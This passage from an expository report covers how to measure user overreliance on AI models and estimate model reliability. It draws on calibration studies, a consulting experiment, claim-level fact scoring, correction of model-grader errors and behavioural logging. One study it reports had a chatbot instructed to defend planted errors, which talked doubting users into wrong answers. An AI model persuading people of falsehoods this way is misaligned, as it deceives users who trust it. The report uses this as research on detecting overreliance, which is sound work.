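| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Users' confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

The gap could be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions to cover the full range of the model's confidence, not the participants' confidence.

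People who thought they knew the subject were no better at judging when the model was right. With GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for participants who expected to answer more than half of the questions on a topic correctly and 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The expected calibration error was about 0.29 in both groups, meaning their confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were overconfident.

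Other participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how much certainty they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest version gave only the level of certainty in the answer. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence, but the AUC, averaged over all three models, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the barest ones.

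Wording had a stronger effect. People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure", which suggested that matching the wording to the model's internal confidence would help. Participants had seen confident and doubtful wording on all kinds of answers, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated this change by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match. Both gaps were smaller in those cases.

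However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Suppose a model picks one of four options and correctly indicates that its answer has only a 40% chance of being right. A user who knows nothing about the subject can only give each of the other three options a 20% chance, so the model's answer is still her best guess, even though she now knows it is probably wrong.

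The experiment gave her no other way to use that knowledge. The lawyer could look up the decisions or compile the list herself, and given the payoffs worked out earlier, she should do so whenever the chance of success is that low. Better judgement about an answer helps people most when they have another way to get the job done. An evaluator who measured only the accuracy of final answers would have missed these participants' improvement.

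The simulation may also understate the effect of matching a model's wording to its confidence. Participants saw wording that had no consistent connection with the model's confidence, so they could not learn that "I am not sure" meant the model was less confident. People who used a product with well-matched wording for a month might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or they might stop noticing it, as Bo and colleagues fear they would with a disclaimer.

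### Consultants on either side of the boundary

The best-known evidence from professionals comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). Its results circulated in 2023, and *Organization Science* published them in March 2026. Of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in the experiment, some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 after watching videos and reading advice on how to use it.

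The researchers describe the limit of a model's abilities as a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides of it. They piloted the tasks to make sure that some fell on each side. Inside the frontier, 385 consultants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Outside it, the other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interviews with company insiders, although a spreadsheet appeared to contain everything the consultants needed. Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from the Harvard centre where several of the researchers work, explains that GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

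| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 improved work on the shoe but harmed work on the brand case. Consultants with GPT-4 were about one-sixth less likely to find the right brand than consultants with no AI, and those who also had the advice were about three-tenths less likely. These are net figures, so GPT-4 may have misled more people than that and helped a few others.

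People who received advice meant to help them use the model well were 11 percentage points less likely to be right than those with GPT-4 alone, although the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.08). People can learn to get more out of a model without learning where it fails, and this may encourage them to use it for tasks beyond its capability as well as those within it.

The last row of the table shows that graders who didn't know the right answer gave higher marks for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence to consultants who had used GPT-4. This was true even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who relied on the quality of the argument would have been more impressed by recommendations that were less likely to be correct.

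Harvard's summary attributes the failure to overreliance, which is probably right, since the consultants with GPT-4 spent less time on the case even though the firm rewarded quality rather than speed. However, the researchers didn't ask the consultants beforehand how well they expected GPT-4 to do, so the results can't show whether the consultants misjudged its reliability or suspected a problem and didn't look for it. The consultants also didn't choose which task to give the model. The experiment included only one task beyond GPT-4's capability, and the designers made it misleading on purpose, so the results don't show how often consultants meet such tasks in their work.

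### Measuring beliefs about the boundary

An evaluator can ask users, before they see any output, how many of 100 requests of a given kind they expect the model to get right. Comparing these estimates with the model's actual reliability shows which tasks users misjudge, and comparing them with what users accept helps explain why they rely on the model too much.

Suppose two lawyers each accept 90% of the model's answers unchecked on all three tasks, and both should check anything below 95% reliability.

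| Task | Reliability | Misinformed lawyer's estimate | Careless lawyer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Contract summaries | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Lists of decisions | 60% | 96% | 60% |

The misinformed lawyer and the careless lawyer have identical records of acceptance and identical losses. The misinformed lawyer behaves almost exactly as she should if her estimates were right, so showing her the true figures might solve the problem. The careless lawyer already knows the figures, so she may need a quicker way to check or a reason to care more about the consequences of errors.

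The same questions can reveal tasks that people avoid for no good reason. If a lawyer wrongly believes that the model is bad at writing letters, she won't ask for one, and a log of her requests won't show the mistake.

Asking again after each answer would show what users learn from experience. If the lawyer's estimate for lists rises from 70% to 85% because the model has just written her a good letter, the evaluator can check whether success on letters predicts success on lists. If it doesn't, the 15-point rise is a mistaken generalization, and it will lead her to give the model more lists. Vafa and colleagues studied the effect of a single answer and suggest following users over time, because people's generalizations may change as they understand the models better.

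These measurements need repeating because the studies all used models from before 2025, and their figures for accuracy and confidence can't establish how well people know the limits of the models they use now. The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and a current model might well solve the brand case. Users have also had years to learn from their mistakes.

Newer models can still have a sharp boundary between tasks they do reliably and tasks they fail, as GPT-6 Astra did on the 50 computer-use tasks described earlier. A user who knew which six tasks it always failed could let it do the rest with very little checking, while one who knew only its average success rate of 87% and required 95% would have to check all 50.

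## Estimating reliability for open-ended answers

Evaluators can usually check easily whether an agent has completed a computer task. Suppose the lawyer instead asks a model for a memo on whether a client can end a lease early. Nineteen of the memo's 20 factual claims are right, but it gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 90. It also leaves out a fee the client would have to pay. Before estimating how reliable the model is at such memos, an evaluator has to decide whether this one counts as a success.

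### What counts as a success

The evaluator should grade the same unit that the user accepts. If a lawyer forwards whole memos to clients, the evaluator should measure the share of memos that are fit to send, because a lease memo can be unfit to send even when 95% of its claims are correct. If she only looks up single facts in the memos, the share of correct claims is more useful.

Grading the claims in a memo can't show what the memo leaves out. To measure that, the evaluator needs a list of points the memo should cover, written before anyone reads the memo. If the memo covers six of the eight points on the list, its coverage is 75%. An evaluator who ignores coverage rewards a model for writing less, because a memo with only three safe claims would score 100% for accuracy.

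Errors also differ in severity. Suppose the evaluator gives 18 ordinary claims a weight of 1 each and two crucial ones, including the notice period, a weight of 10 each. With only the notice period wrong, the memo scores 28 out of 38, or 74%. If the wrong claim had been an ordinary one, it would have scored 97%. *VetScore* (2026) uses risk weights in a similar way for answers to veterinary questions. A simpler approach is to list the faults that make a memo unusable and fail any memo that has one. The evaluator can then compare the share of memos that pass with the lawyer's 95% bar for skipping a check.

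Competent graders may still disagree. Suppose two experienced lawyers grade 100 memos. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80 memos, but two people who each passed 80 memos at random would agree on about 68. The model's reliability is 70% if a memo has to satisfy both lawyers and 90% if it has to satisfy only one. Grading more memos won't narrow that range. Asking the lawyers to discuss the disputed memos might narrow it, since some disputes will come from a missed sentence or a vague instruction. If the rest reflect real differences of opinion, the evaluator should report the remaining range.

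### Splitting an answer into claims

Claim-by-claim grading became popular with a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied to biographies written by language models. Annotators split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, then checked the statements against Wikipedia. The score for an answer $y$ is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

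and a model's FActScore is the average over the answers it gives, leaving out refusals. The ChatGPT of the time made about 35 claims per biography and scored 58%. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the facts in the source don't conflict or overlap. Biographies and Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but legal memos do not. Lawyers argue about what a court decision supports, a notice period matters more than a landlord's address, and decisions conflict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three assumptions.

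An unsupported claim isn't always false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from the search engine Perplexity, they found that five were subjective and three were annotators' mistakes. Others concerned things that Wikipedia didn't mention.

Later methods automate more of the work. SAFE (2024) checks claims with web searches, VeriScore (2024) skips claims that can't be verified, and FastFact (2025) makes fewer searches. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran all three on the same 380 answers. SAFE produced an average of 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34 and FastFact 17. An answer with two errors, each counted as one false claim, would score 98% if split into 94 claims and 88% if split into 17. Claim scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluator splits every answer in the same way.

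Models that split answers into separate claims seldom misstate the original. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) manually checked 410 claims and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that made sense only in context. *VetScore* reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, but correcting them changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 across all 120.

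A rare splitting mistake can still matter if it hides a serious error. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that splitting a statement can produce claims that are true but no longer represent the original. If the lease memo's "the client must give 30 days' notice" becomes "the client must give notice", the most important error in the memo disappears. The best size for a claim also depends on the system that checks it, according to earlier work cited in *CREDENCE* (2026), so an evaluator should test splitting and checking together.

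Wang and colleagues try to avoid these problems by keeping sentences whole where possible. Their method maps the connections between the people, dates and other things in a sentence. If the connections form a long chain or fall into separate groups, the method checks each one and searches again for evidence on those it couldn't settle. It checks simpler sentences in one step.

### From claims to whole answers

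A model can get most claims right and still get few whole answers right. If an answer contains $n$ independent claims and each is right with probability $p$, the chance that it has no errors is $p^n$. With 20 claims, that chance is 67% if each claim is 98% reliable and 36% if each is 95% reliable.

Claims in the same answer are rarely independent. A model that mistakes the type of lease will probably get several later points wrong too. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score on biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so errors were concentrated in the biographies of lesser-known people. Errors were also more common towards the end of an answer, probably in part because early mistakes led to later ones.

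When errors cluster like this, more answers are error-free than the formula predicts, but the flawed answers contain more errors each. The table shows three ways errors could be distributed across 20-claim answers with an average claim reliability of 95%.

| Pattern of errors | Answers with no errors | Errors per flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 1.6 |
| Claims 99% reliable on half the topics, 91% on the rest | 48% | 1.9 |
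| One answer in 20 entirely wrong, the rest perfect | 95% | 20 |

The share of claims that are right only loosely limits the share of answers with no errors. If 98% of claims are right, anywhere from 60% to 98% of 20-claim answers could be free of errors. If 95% are right, the range is 0% to 95%. An evaluator who wants to know how many answers are free of errors should count those answers directly.

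OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error for four models, all now old. The shares were 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5-thinking, and 12.7% and 22.0% for o3. If errors were independent, about 29% of GPT-5-thinking's responses and 70% of o3's would have contained an error of some kind. The reported shares of responses may be lower because errors cluster in the same responses, because the chart counts only responses with major errors, or both. o3's share of wrong claims was nearly three times GPT-5-thinking's, while its share of responses with a major error was more than four times as high.

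Like grouped test questions, claims from the same memo also provide less information than the same number of independent claims. Suppose an evaluator grades 100 memos with 20 claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same memo is 0.2. The 2,000 claims provide about as much information as 417 independent ones.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Expert grading is expensive, so evaluators often use a language model as the grader. The grader's errors distort the score, but evaluators can correct for them if they know how often the grader errs.

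In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) also had GPT-4 judge its own plans for the block-rearranging task described earlier. The separate checking program found that 55 of the 100 final plans were valid. GPT-4 accepted 54 of those 55, but also 38 of the 45 invalid plans. It therefore judged 92% of the plans valid, when only 55% were.

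A grader's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, here 54/55, or 98.2%. Its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 7/45, or 15.6%. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the grader's pass rate is

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for $\theta$ to give the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests:

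$$\theta = \frac{\text{pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.92 + 0.156 - 1}{0.982 + 0.156 - 1} \approx 0.55$$

The formula recovers the 55% exactly because the error rates come from the same 100 plans. On new plans, those rates would only be estimates, and small inaccuracies in them would greatly change the corrected success rate. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is just 0.14, so each one-point change in the pass rate changes the corrected rate by about seven points. The specificity also comes from only 45 plans, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 8% to 29%. Across that interval, the corrected success rate would range from zero to 77%.

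A grader that guesses at random has a $J$ of 0, so its pass rate contains no information about the true success rate. That is why *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random grading among the estimator's assumptions.

These figures may understate how well GPT-4 graded first drafts. In the experiment, it revised each plan until it approved the result or had made 15 attempts. It kept revising the invalid plans it rejected but stopped when it wrongly approved one, so the final plans included an unusually large share of invalid plans that it had mistaken for valid ones. Evaluators of a product that revises its work this way should measure the grader's errors on the final versions, because those are the ones users see.

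Error rates from one task may not hold for another, even a very similar one. Mystery Blocksworld is the Blocksworld puzzle with the names of objects and actions disguised. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), a model recognised only 3 of 100 correct plans for Mystery Blocksworld, although it rejected nearly all the invalid ones. Graders were far too strict on this version, after being far too lenient on the ordinary one. Using error rates from the ordinary puzzle to correct grades on the disguised one would have given badly wrong results.

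### How good current graders are

Newer graders are often better, but their quality varies greatly with the task and the method:

| Grader and task | Right answers passed | Wrong answers failed | $J$ | Change in corrected figure per one-point change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, block plans | 98% | 16% | 0.14 | 7.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, factual sentences, one check | 95% | 16% | 0.11 | 9.4 points |
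| GPT-5.1, factual sentences, *ElementCheck* method | 67% | 80% | 0.47 | 2.1 points |
| Model grader, pairs of review comments | 87% | 97% | 0.84 | 1.2 points |

The two middle rows come from Wang and colleagues, who counted a sentence as wrong if the evidence contradicted it or was insufficient. If evidence supported 90% of a model's sentences, GPT-5.1 would pass only about 62% of them, while GPT-4o-mini would pass 93%. GPT-4o-mini would still pass 89% if evidence supported only half the sentences, so a user could learn little from GPT-4o-mini's grades about whether a model was reliable.

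The grader in the last row had an easier task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), it judged whether two comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers estimated its error rates from 164 pairs of comments and had to assume that the same rates held for all 65,704 pairs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of that kind of assumption failing. Two graders marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and $J$ ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 depending on the grader, the model and the subject. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but one grader's raw marks showed it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

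An evaluator who compares two kinds of task needs separate human grades for each. If a grader is good at spotting faulty letters but poor at spotting invented cases in lists of court decisions, using one set of error rates for both could make the lists look more reliable than the letters.

### Adding a few human grades

Another way to use human grades avoids dividing by $J$. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the model grades all of them, including the sample. The evaluator then starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it:

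$$\hat\theta = \text{human rate on sample} + \lambda\,(\text{model's rate on all answers} - \text{model's rate on sample})$$

Suppose people pass 72 of 100 sampled memos, and the model grader passes 84 of the same 100 but only 80% of all 2,000 memos. The sample seems to have been a little better than the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate falls from 72% to 68%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it falls to 70%. The PPI++ method chooses the $\lambda$ whose estimate should vary least from sample to sample. If the grader is almost useless, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human pass rate.

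Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods he compared. It correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside its 95% interval of 6 to 24 points. A statistical correction can't make up for a grader that poor, and Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when $J$ is low.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that adjustments of this kind become biased if the true success rate in the human-graded sample differs from the rate in the answers under test. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains accurate in that case if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Drawing the sample at random from the answers under test avoids the problem for both methods.

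If people are going to grade some answers anyway, the evaluator could also ignore the model grader and report the human result. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction does better than this, assuming an unlimited supply of model grades. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, their condition for a large human sample simplifies to

$$\theta(1-\theta) > \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

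A grader that is right 90% of the time meets this condition only when the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. If the true success rate is 95%, the lawyer's bar, the grader has to be right about 96% of the time, and if it is 98%, more than 98% of the time. The correction is therefore least useful for highly reliable models, where an evaluator most needs precision to decide whether users can skip their checks.

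Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark. For the lawyer's memos, a few hundred careful human grades may well be more useful than thousands from a model.

### Confidence in long answers

The lawyer can't use a success rate for memos in general to decide which memo, or which part of one, to check. Semantic entropy works for short answers but not for whole memos. Ten memos on the same lease will all differ in some detail, so each forms its own group, and the entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, even if all ten are sound.

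Researchers therefore estimate confidence for each claim. They can generate ten more memos and count how many support a claim in the original. If nine of the ten give the same notice period, that claim gets a score of 0.9. A low score may mean only that the other memos left the point out. To avoid this, an evaluator can turn the claim into a question, such as "How much notice must the client give?", and compare several answers to it. However, each claim then has to make sense on its own, which *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* identifies as a difficulty.

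As with short answers, neither score guarantees that a consistent claim is true. If the model wrongly gives a 30-day notice period every time, that claim gets a perfect score. An evaluator has to test the scores against graded claims before treating them as probabilities. Yona and colleagues cite AUCs of only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini's confidence when it writes biographies.

Conformal prediction can turn imperfect confidence scores into a guarantee about whole answers. Suppose an evaluator has 99 past memos with graded claims. For each memo, they note the highest score of any wrong claim, or zero if every claim is right. They take the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers, say 0.82. The system then deletes every claim with a score of 0.82 or less from new memos before the lawyer sees them. At least 90% of new memos will then contain no wrong claims.

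The guarantee holds because, if a new memo comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest old score, and when it is no higher, the system deletes every wrong claim. In general, to keep the chance of an error at or below $\alpha$ with $n$ graded answers, the evaluator uses the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest.

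The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate. Poor scores lead to more deletions, which might include the warning about the fee. Deleting the entire memo would also satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If 90% of the lawyer's requests are for letters and 10% are for lists of decisions, the guarantee can hold even though every list contains an error. She would need a separate threshold for each kind of task, with its own graded answers. If a lenient model graded those answers, the guarantee would cover only whether claims meet that model's grading standard, not whether they are true.

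Developers can also train a model to output the probability that each of its claims is right. One common reward is based on the Brier score. For an output of $s$, the penalty is $(s-1)^2$ when the claim is right and $s^2$ when it is wrong. If a claim has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for an output of 70% and 0.30 for an output of 100%. The average penalty is lowest at 70%, so training favours accurate probabilities.

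This result assumes that the grades used in training are correct. If the grades came from the GPT-4 grader in the Blocksworld study, a model that claimed 92% confidence in every plan would get a better reward than one that claimed the true 55%. Even with perfect grades, the training doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar requests, so an evaluator has to test calibration on those requests.

Yona and colleagues make a more modest proposal, that a model's wording should match its internal confidence. A model that writes "I am confident" should be likely to give the same answer if asked again. They consider this feasible in principle because it depends only on the model's internal state, not on whether the answer is true. Such wording would help the lawyer spot answers that might change between attempts, but not errors the model makes consistently.

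### When people disagree about what is right

Now suppose the lawyer asks the model whether she should leave her firm for a less demanding job. She can verify some of the answer, such as the claims about her pension. But the recommendation depends on how she weighs money against free time, and sensible people in her position would make different choices. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, which they argue makes overreliance harder to detect and potentially more consequential.

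An evaluator can replace the missing answer key with a rubric, expert preferences or later outcomes, but each of these answers a different question.

| Substitute | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Whether the advice meets stated standards | Advice can meet all of them and still be bad for the person |
| Expert preference | Which of two answers experts like better | Both answers may be bad |
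| Later outcomes | Whether people who get the advice fare better on average | Results come late, and many other things affect them |

A rubric for the career question might require the answer to ask about the lawyer's savings, present the case for staying, and avoid inventing facts about her contract. People with very different values can agree on these standards, so a rubric is a good way to catch advice that almost anyone would consider careless. It is much less convincing with items such as "encourages ambition", because it then measures agreement with whoever wrote it.

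Expert preferences are useful for choosing between two versions of a product. If career advisers prefer the new version's answer 70% of the time, they probably consider it an improvement. That doesn't mean 70% of its answers are good, and the advisers may care about different things from the lawyer. They may also favor polished answers, as the graders in the consulting experiment did.

Outcomes seem closest to what the lawyer cares about, but Samani and Atkeson note that a measured outcome can be noisy, delayed, incomplete or only a proxy. Even if she is happy a year after leaving, she might have been just as happy had she stayed. An evaluator could account for that by giving the model's advice to a random half of a large group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of satisfied people from 60% to 65%, the evaluator would need about 1,470 people in each half. By the time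 the results came in, the company might have replaced the model. The experiment would also measure the average benefit of the advice, not the probability that a particular recommendation is right.

None of these results can replace the model's reliability in the earlier formula for when to check an answer. That formula requires the probability of an error and how bad each error would be, and here people don't agree on what an error is. If informed graders with the same facts disagree about the recommendation because their values differ, the evaluator shouldn't give a reliability figure for it. They could instead report that 95% of the factual claims were right and that advisers were evenly split on whether she should leave.

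Other disagreements do have a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet. For example, two doctors may disagree about a diagnosis that a biopsy will settle next week. The evaluator should wait for the biopsy or, if the figure is needed sooner, give a range that covers both opinions. It is also best to withhold a figure when the only available grader is so weak that the corrected interval covers most of the scale, as it did for the Blocksworld plans. In that case, finding better graders may make a reliability figure possible.

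## Measuring reliance on open-ended work

Suppose the lawyer receives the flawed lease memo described earlier, which gives a notice period of 30 days instead of 90 and omits a fee. She could send it unchanged, correct a sentence, copy two paragraphs into a letter of her own, or restate its argument in her own words. She might instead ask only for an outline and write the memo herself, covering the points in the model's outline. She relies on the model in every case, but "accepted" or "rejected" adequately describes what she did only if she sends the memo unchanged.

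In a long conversation, there may be no single point at which the user makes a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user choosing between two options who agrees with a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation. Whether she relied on the model depends on whether the evaluator counts the argument or the recommendation.

They suggest measuring how much users edit the model's output, how close the final result is to that output in meaning, which parts users keep, and how users check the output. They didn't test these measures, and any one of them can mislead an evaluator who uses it alone.

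### Edits, meaning and components

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a figure between 0, for an unchanged text, and 1:

$$\text{normalized edit distance} = \frac{\text{edits needed}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Edit distance is a fair measure of how much of the model's text a user kept, but a poor measure of whether the user examined it. Suppose the lease memo has 1,000 words. One lawyer corrects the notice period from 30 days to 90 and changes nothing else, for an edit distance of 0.001. Another replaces 400 words to suit the firm's style but leaves the notice period at 30 days, for an edit distance of 0.4. By this measure, the lawyer who corrected the serious error appears to rely on the model far more than the one who left it in.

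It also misses borrowed ideas, because little of the model's text survives if the lawyer rewrites the whole argument in her own words. Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning, can detect this reliance. But two memos that differ only in the notice period will usually have almost the same embeddings. Lawyers who work on the same lease without AI will also write similar memos, so the evaluator needs some of their memos as a baseline. If similarity to the model's memo averages 0.80 for unaided lawyers and 0.86 for aided ones, only the difference of 0.06 is evidence of the model's influence.

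Component-level acceptance records which parts the user kept, changed or dropped. Of the memo's 20 claims, 19 are right. A lawyer who keeps the wrong claim and 14 right ones has accepted 75% of the claims, and so has a lawyer who drops the wrong claim and keeps 15 right ones. The evaluator therefore has to grade the claims and report acceptance of right and wrong ones separately. Even then, the measure doesn't cover omissions the lawyer accepts, such as the missing fee.

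Influence over many turns is even harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether a model's early suggestions anchor later decisions, but a transcript can't show what the user would have decided without them. An experiment could test for this influence by giving half of a group of lawyers an outline that starts with negotiation and the other half one that starts with going to court. If 70% of the lawyers with the negotiation outline recommend negotiation, compared with 40% of the others, the choice of outline affected the advice, even if none of the outline's wording appears in the final text.

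### Signs of checking

An evaluator can also record whether users open sources, run code, ask follow-up questions or spend time on an output before using it. These records help distinguish users who checked an output before accepting it from those who didn't, but they are imperfect evidence. An experienced lawyer may read a letter carefully, find nothing to change, and leave no trace except a short delay. Another may open a court decision and close it without reading it.

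Planted errors can help estimate how often a group reads outputs carefully. Suppose careful readers catch 80% of planted errors and skimmers catch none. If the whole group catches 20%, its members read about a quarter of the outputs carefully, though the estimate doesn't identify which ones.

### Planted errors in longer tasks

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, combined planted errors with detailed records of behaviour. Their 77 participants worked with a GPT-4 chatbot on three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

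| Task | Planted errors | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A plausible but wrong ranking | How much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarize a 700-word science article | 11 altered facts | Share of the errors left in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the errors left in the plan |

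A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers divided these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar ones. Of 154 groups, they kept 54 whose overreliance scores were consistent in data they had set aside. Eighteen of those had clearly high or low scores, and the other 36 did not. The researchers describe five patterns:

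| Behaviour | Task | More overreliance | Less overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, with no edits | One to three times, often with edits |
| Reading the task at the start | Article, trip | – | Careful reading before using the chatbot |
| Consulting the answer | Survival | Going back to it for each item | Reading it, then ranking the items alone |
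| Moving around the page | Article | Fast scrolling and long pastes | Precise edits to particular passages |
| Pausing before a new question | Survival | Doubting the answer, then adopting it | – |

The participants who paused had often noticed that something was wrong. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors. One participant explained why they disagreed with it but reported that "it convinced me". If follow-up questions in a log were counted as checks, these people would appear to have verified the answers, although they had consulted only the chatbot that made the errors. The pattern covers just nine participants.

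These behaviours are related to missed errors, but nobody has shown that they can identify an overreliant user. Liu and colleagues consider their data insufficient for a predictive model. They gave every window the participant's score for the whole task, so careful and careless periods of work within a task received the same score. None of the patterns appeared in all three tasks. The time limit may also have led people to copy quickly, whatever they thought of the chatbot.

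Another weakness of the overreliance scores is that they depend on how many errors a participant saw. On the trip task, the chatbot gave false details when participants asked about the relevant topics, but the score appears to be calculated out of all 20 errors for everyone. Someone who sees five errors and keeps four would score 20%, despite accepting 80% of the errors they saw, while someone who sees all 20 and keeps eight would score 40%. Evaluators who plant errors in a conversation should record which ones each user sees.

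### How much of the work users hand over

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance by the work a tool saves. They convert recordings of a person's screen and keyboard into a list of $n$ steps. A language model, GPT-5.2, then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have needed without AI, which gives a longer list of $m$ steps. The score is the share of steps saved:

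$$\text{offloading score} = \frac{m-n}{m}$$

Suppose the lawyer writes a memo in 20 steps and uses AI for four of them, each of which would have taken six steps by hand. Without AI she would have needed $16 + 24 = 40$ steps, so her score is 0.5. If she adds ten steps of checking and the method counts them in both lists, her score falls to $(50-30)/50 = 0.4$. Ten extra steps spent adjusting the layout would also lower it to 0.4.

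To test the score, the researchers asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should give higher scores to the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The paper's abstract reports a 43% increase, but these averages give 46%. The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group (15.2%, compared with 5.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Self-reported mental effort was almost the same in both groups.

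The result is promising, but it depends heavily on GPT-5.2's estimates. Both groups averaged about the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 with one hour and 18 with four. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that each of these steps replaced about eight human steps in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group. People in a hurry may well hand over bigger pieces of work, and the one-hour group did reuse AI output directly more often. But an error in the estimated savings would also make the score wrong. Participants rated a sample of the imagined steps from their own work and gave over 60% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility. The estimates are also for an average person, so they overstate the savings for experts and understate them for beginners.

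Handing half a job to a reliable tool may be a good decision, so a high offloading score isn't evidence of overreliance by itself. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore combined the score with how well developers could answer ten questions about the code they had submitted. They suggest setting a limit on offloading at the level above which understanding tends to become unacceptably poor.

The data offer little support for any particular limit. Across all participants, the correlation between offloading and understanding was −0.145, which could easily be chance with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded a cluster of about 30% of participants, who offloaded a lot but still understood their code. Leaving out people who don't fit a trend usually strengthens it, so the stronger figure needs testing on new participants. Some people in the cluster said they had used AI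 for features they didn't know how to build, and the researchers think they were using it to learn. A single limit for everyone could have classed them as overreliant.

### Judging reliance by its outcome

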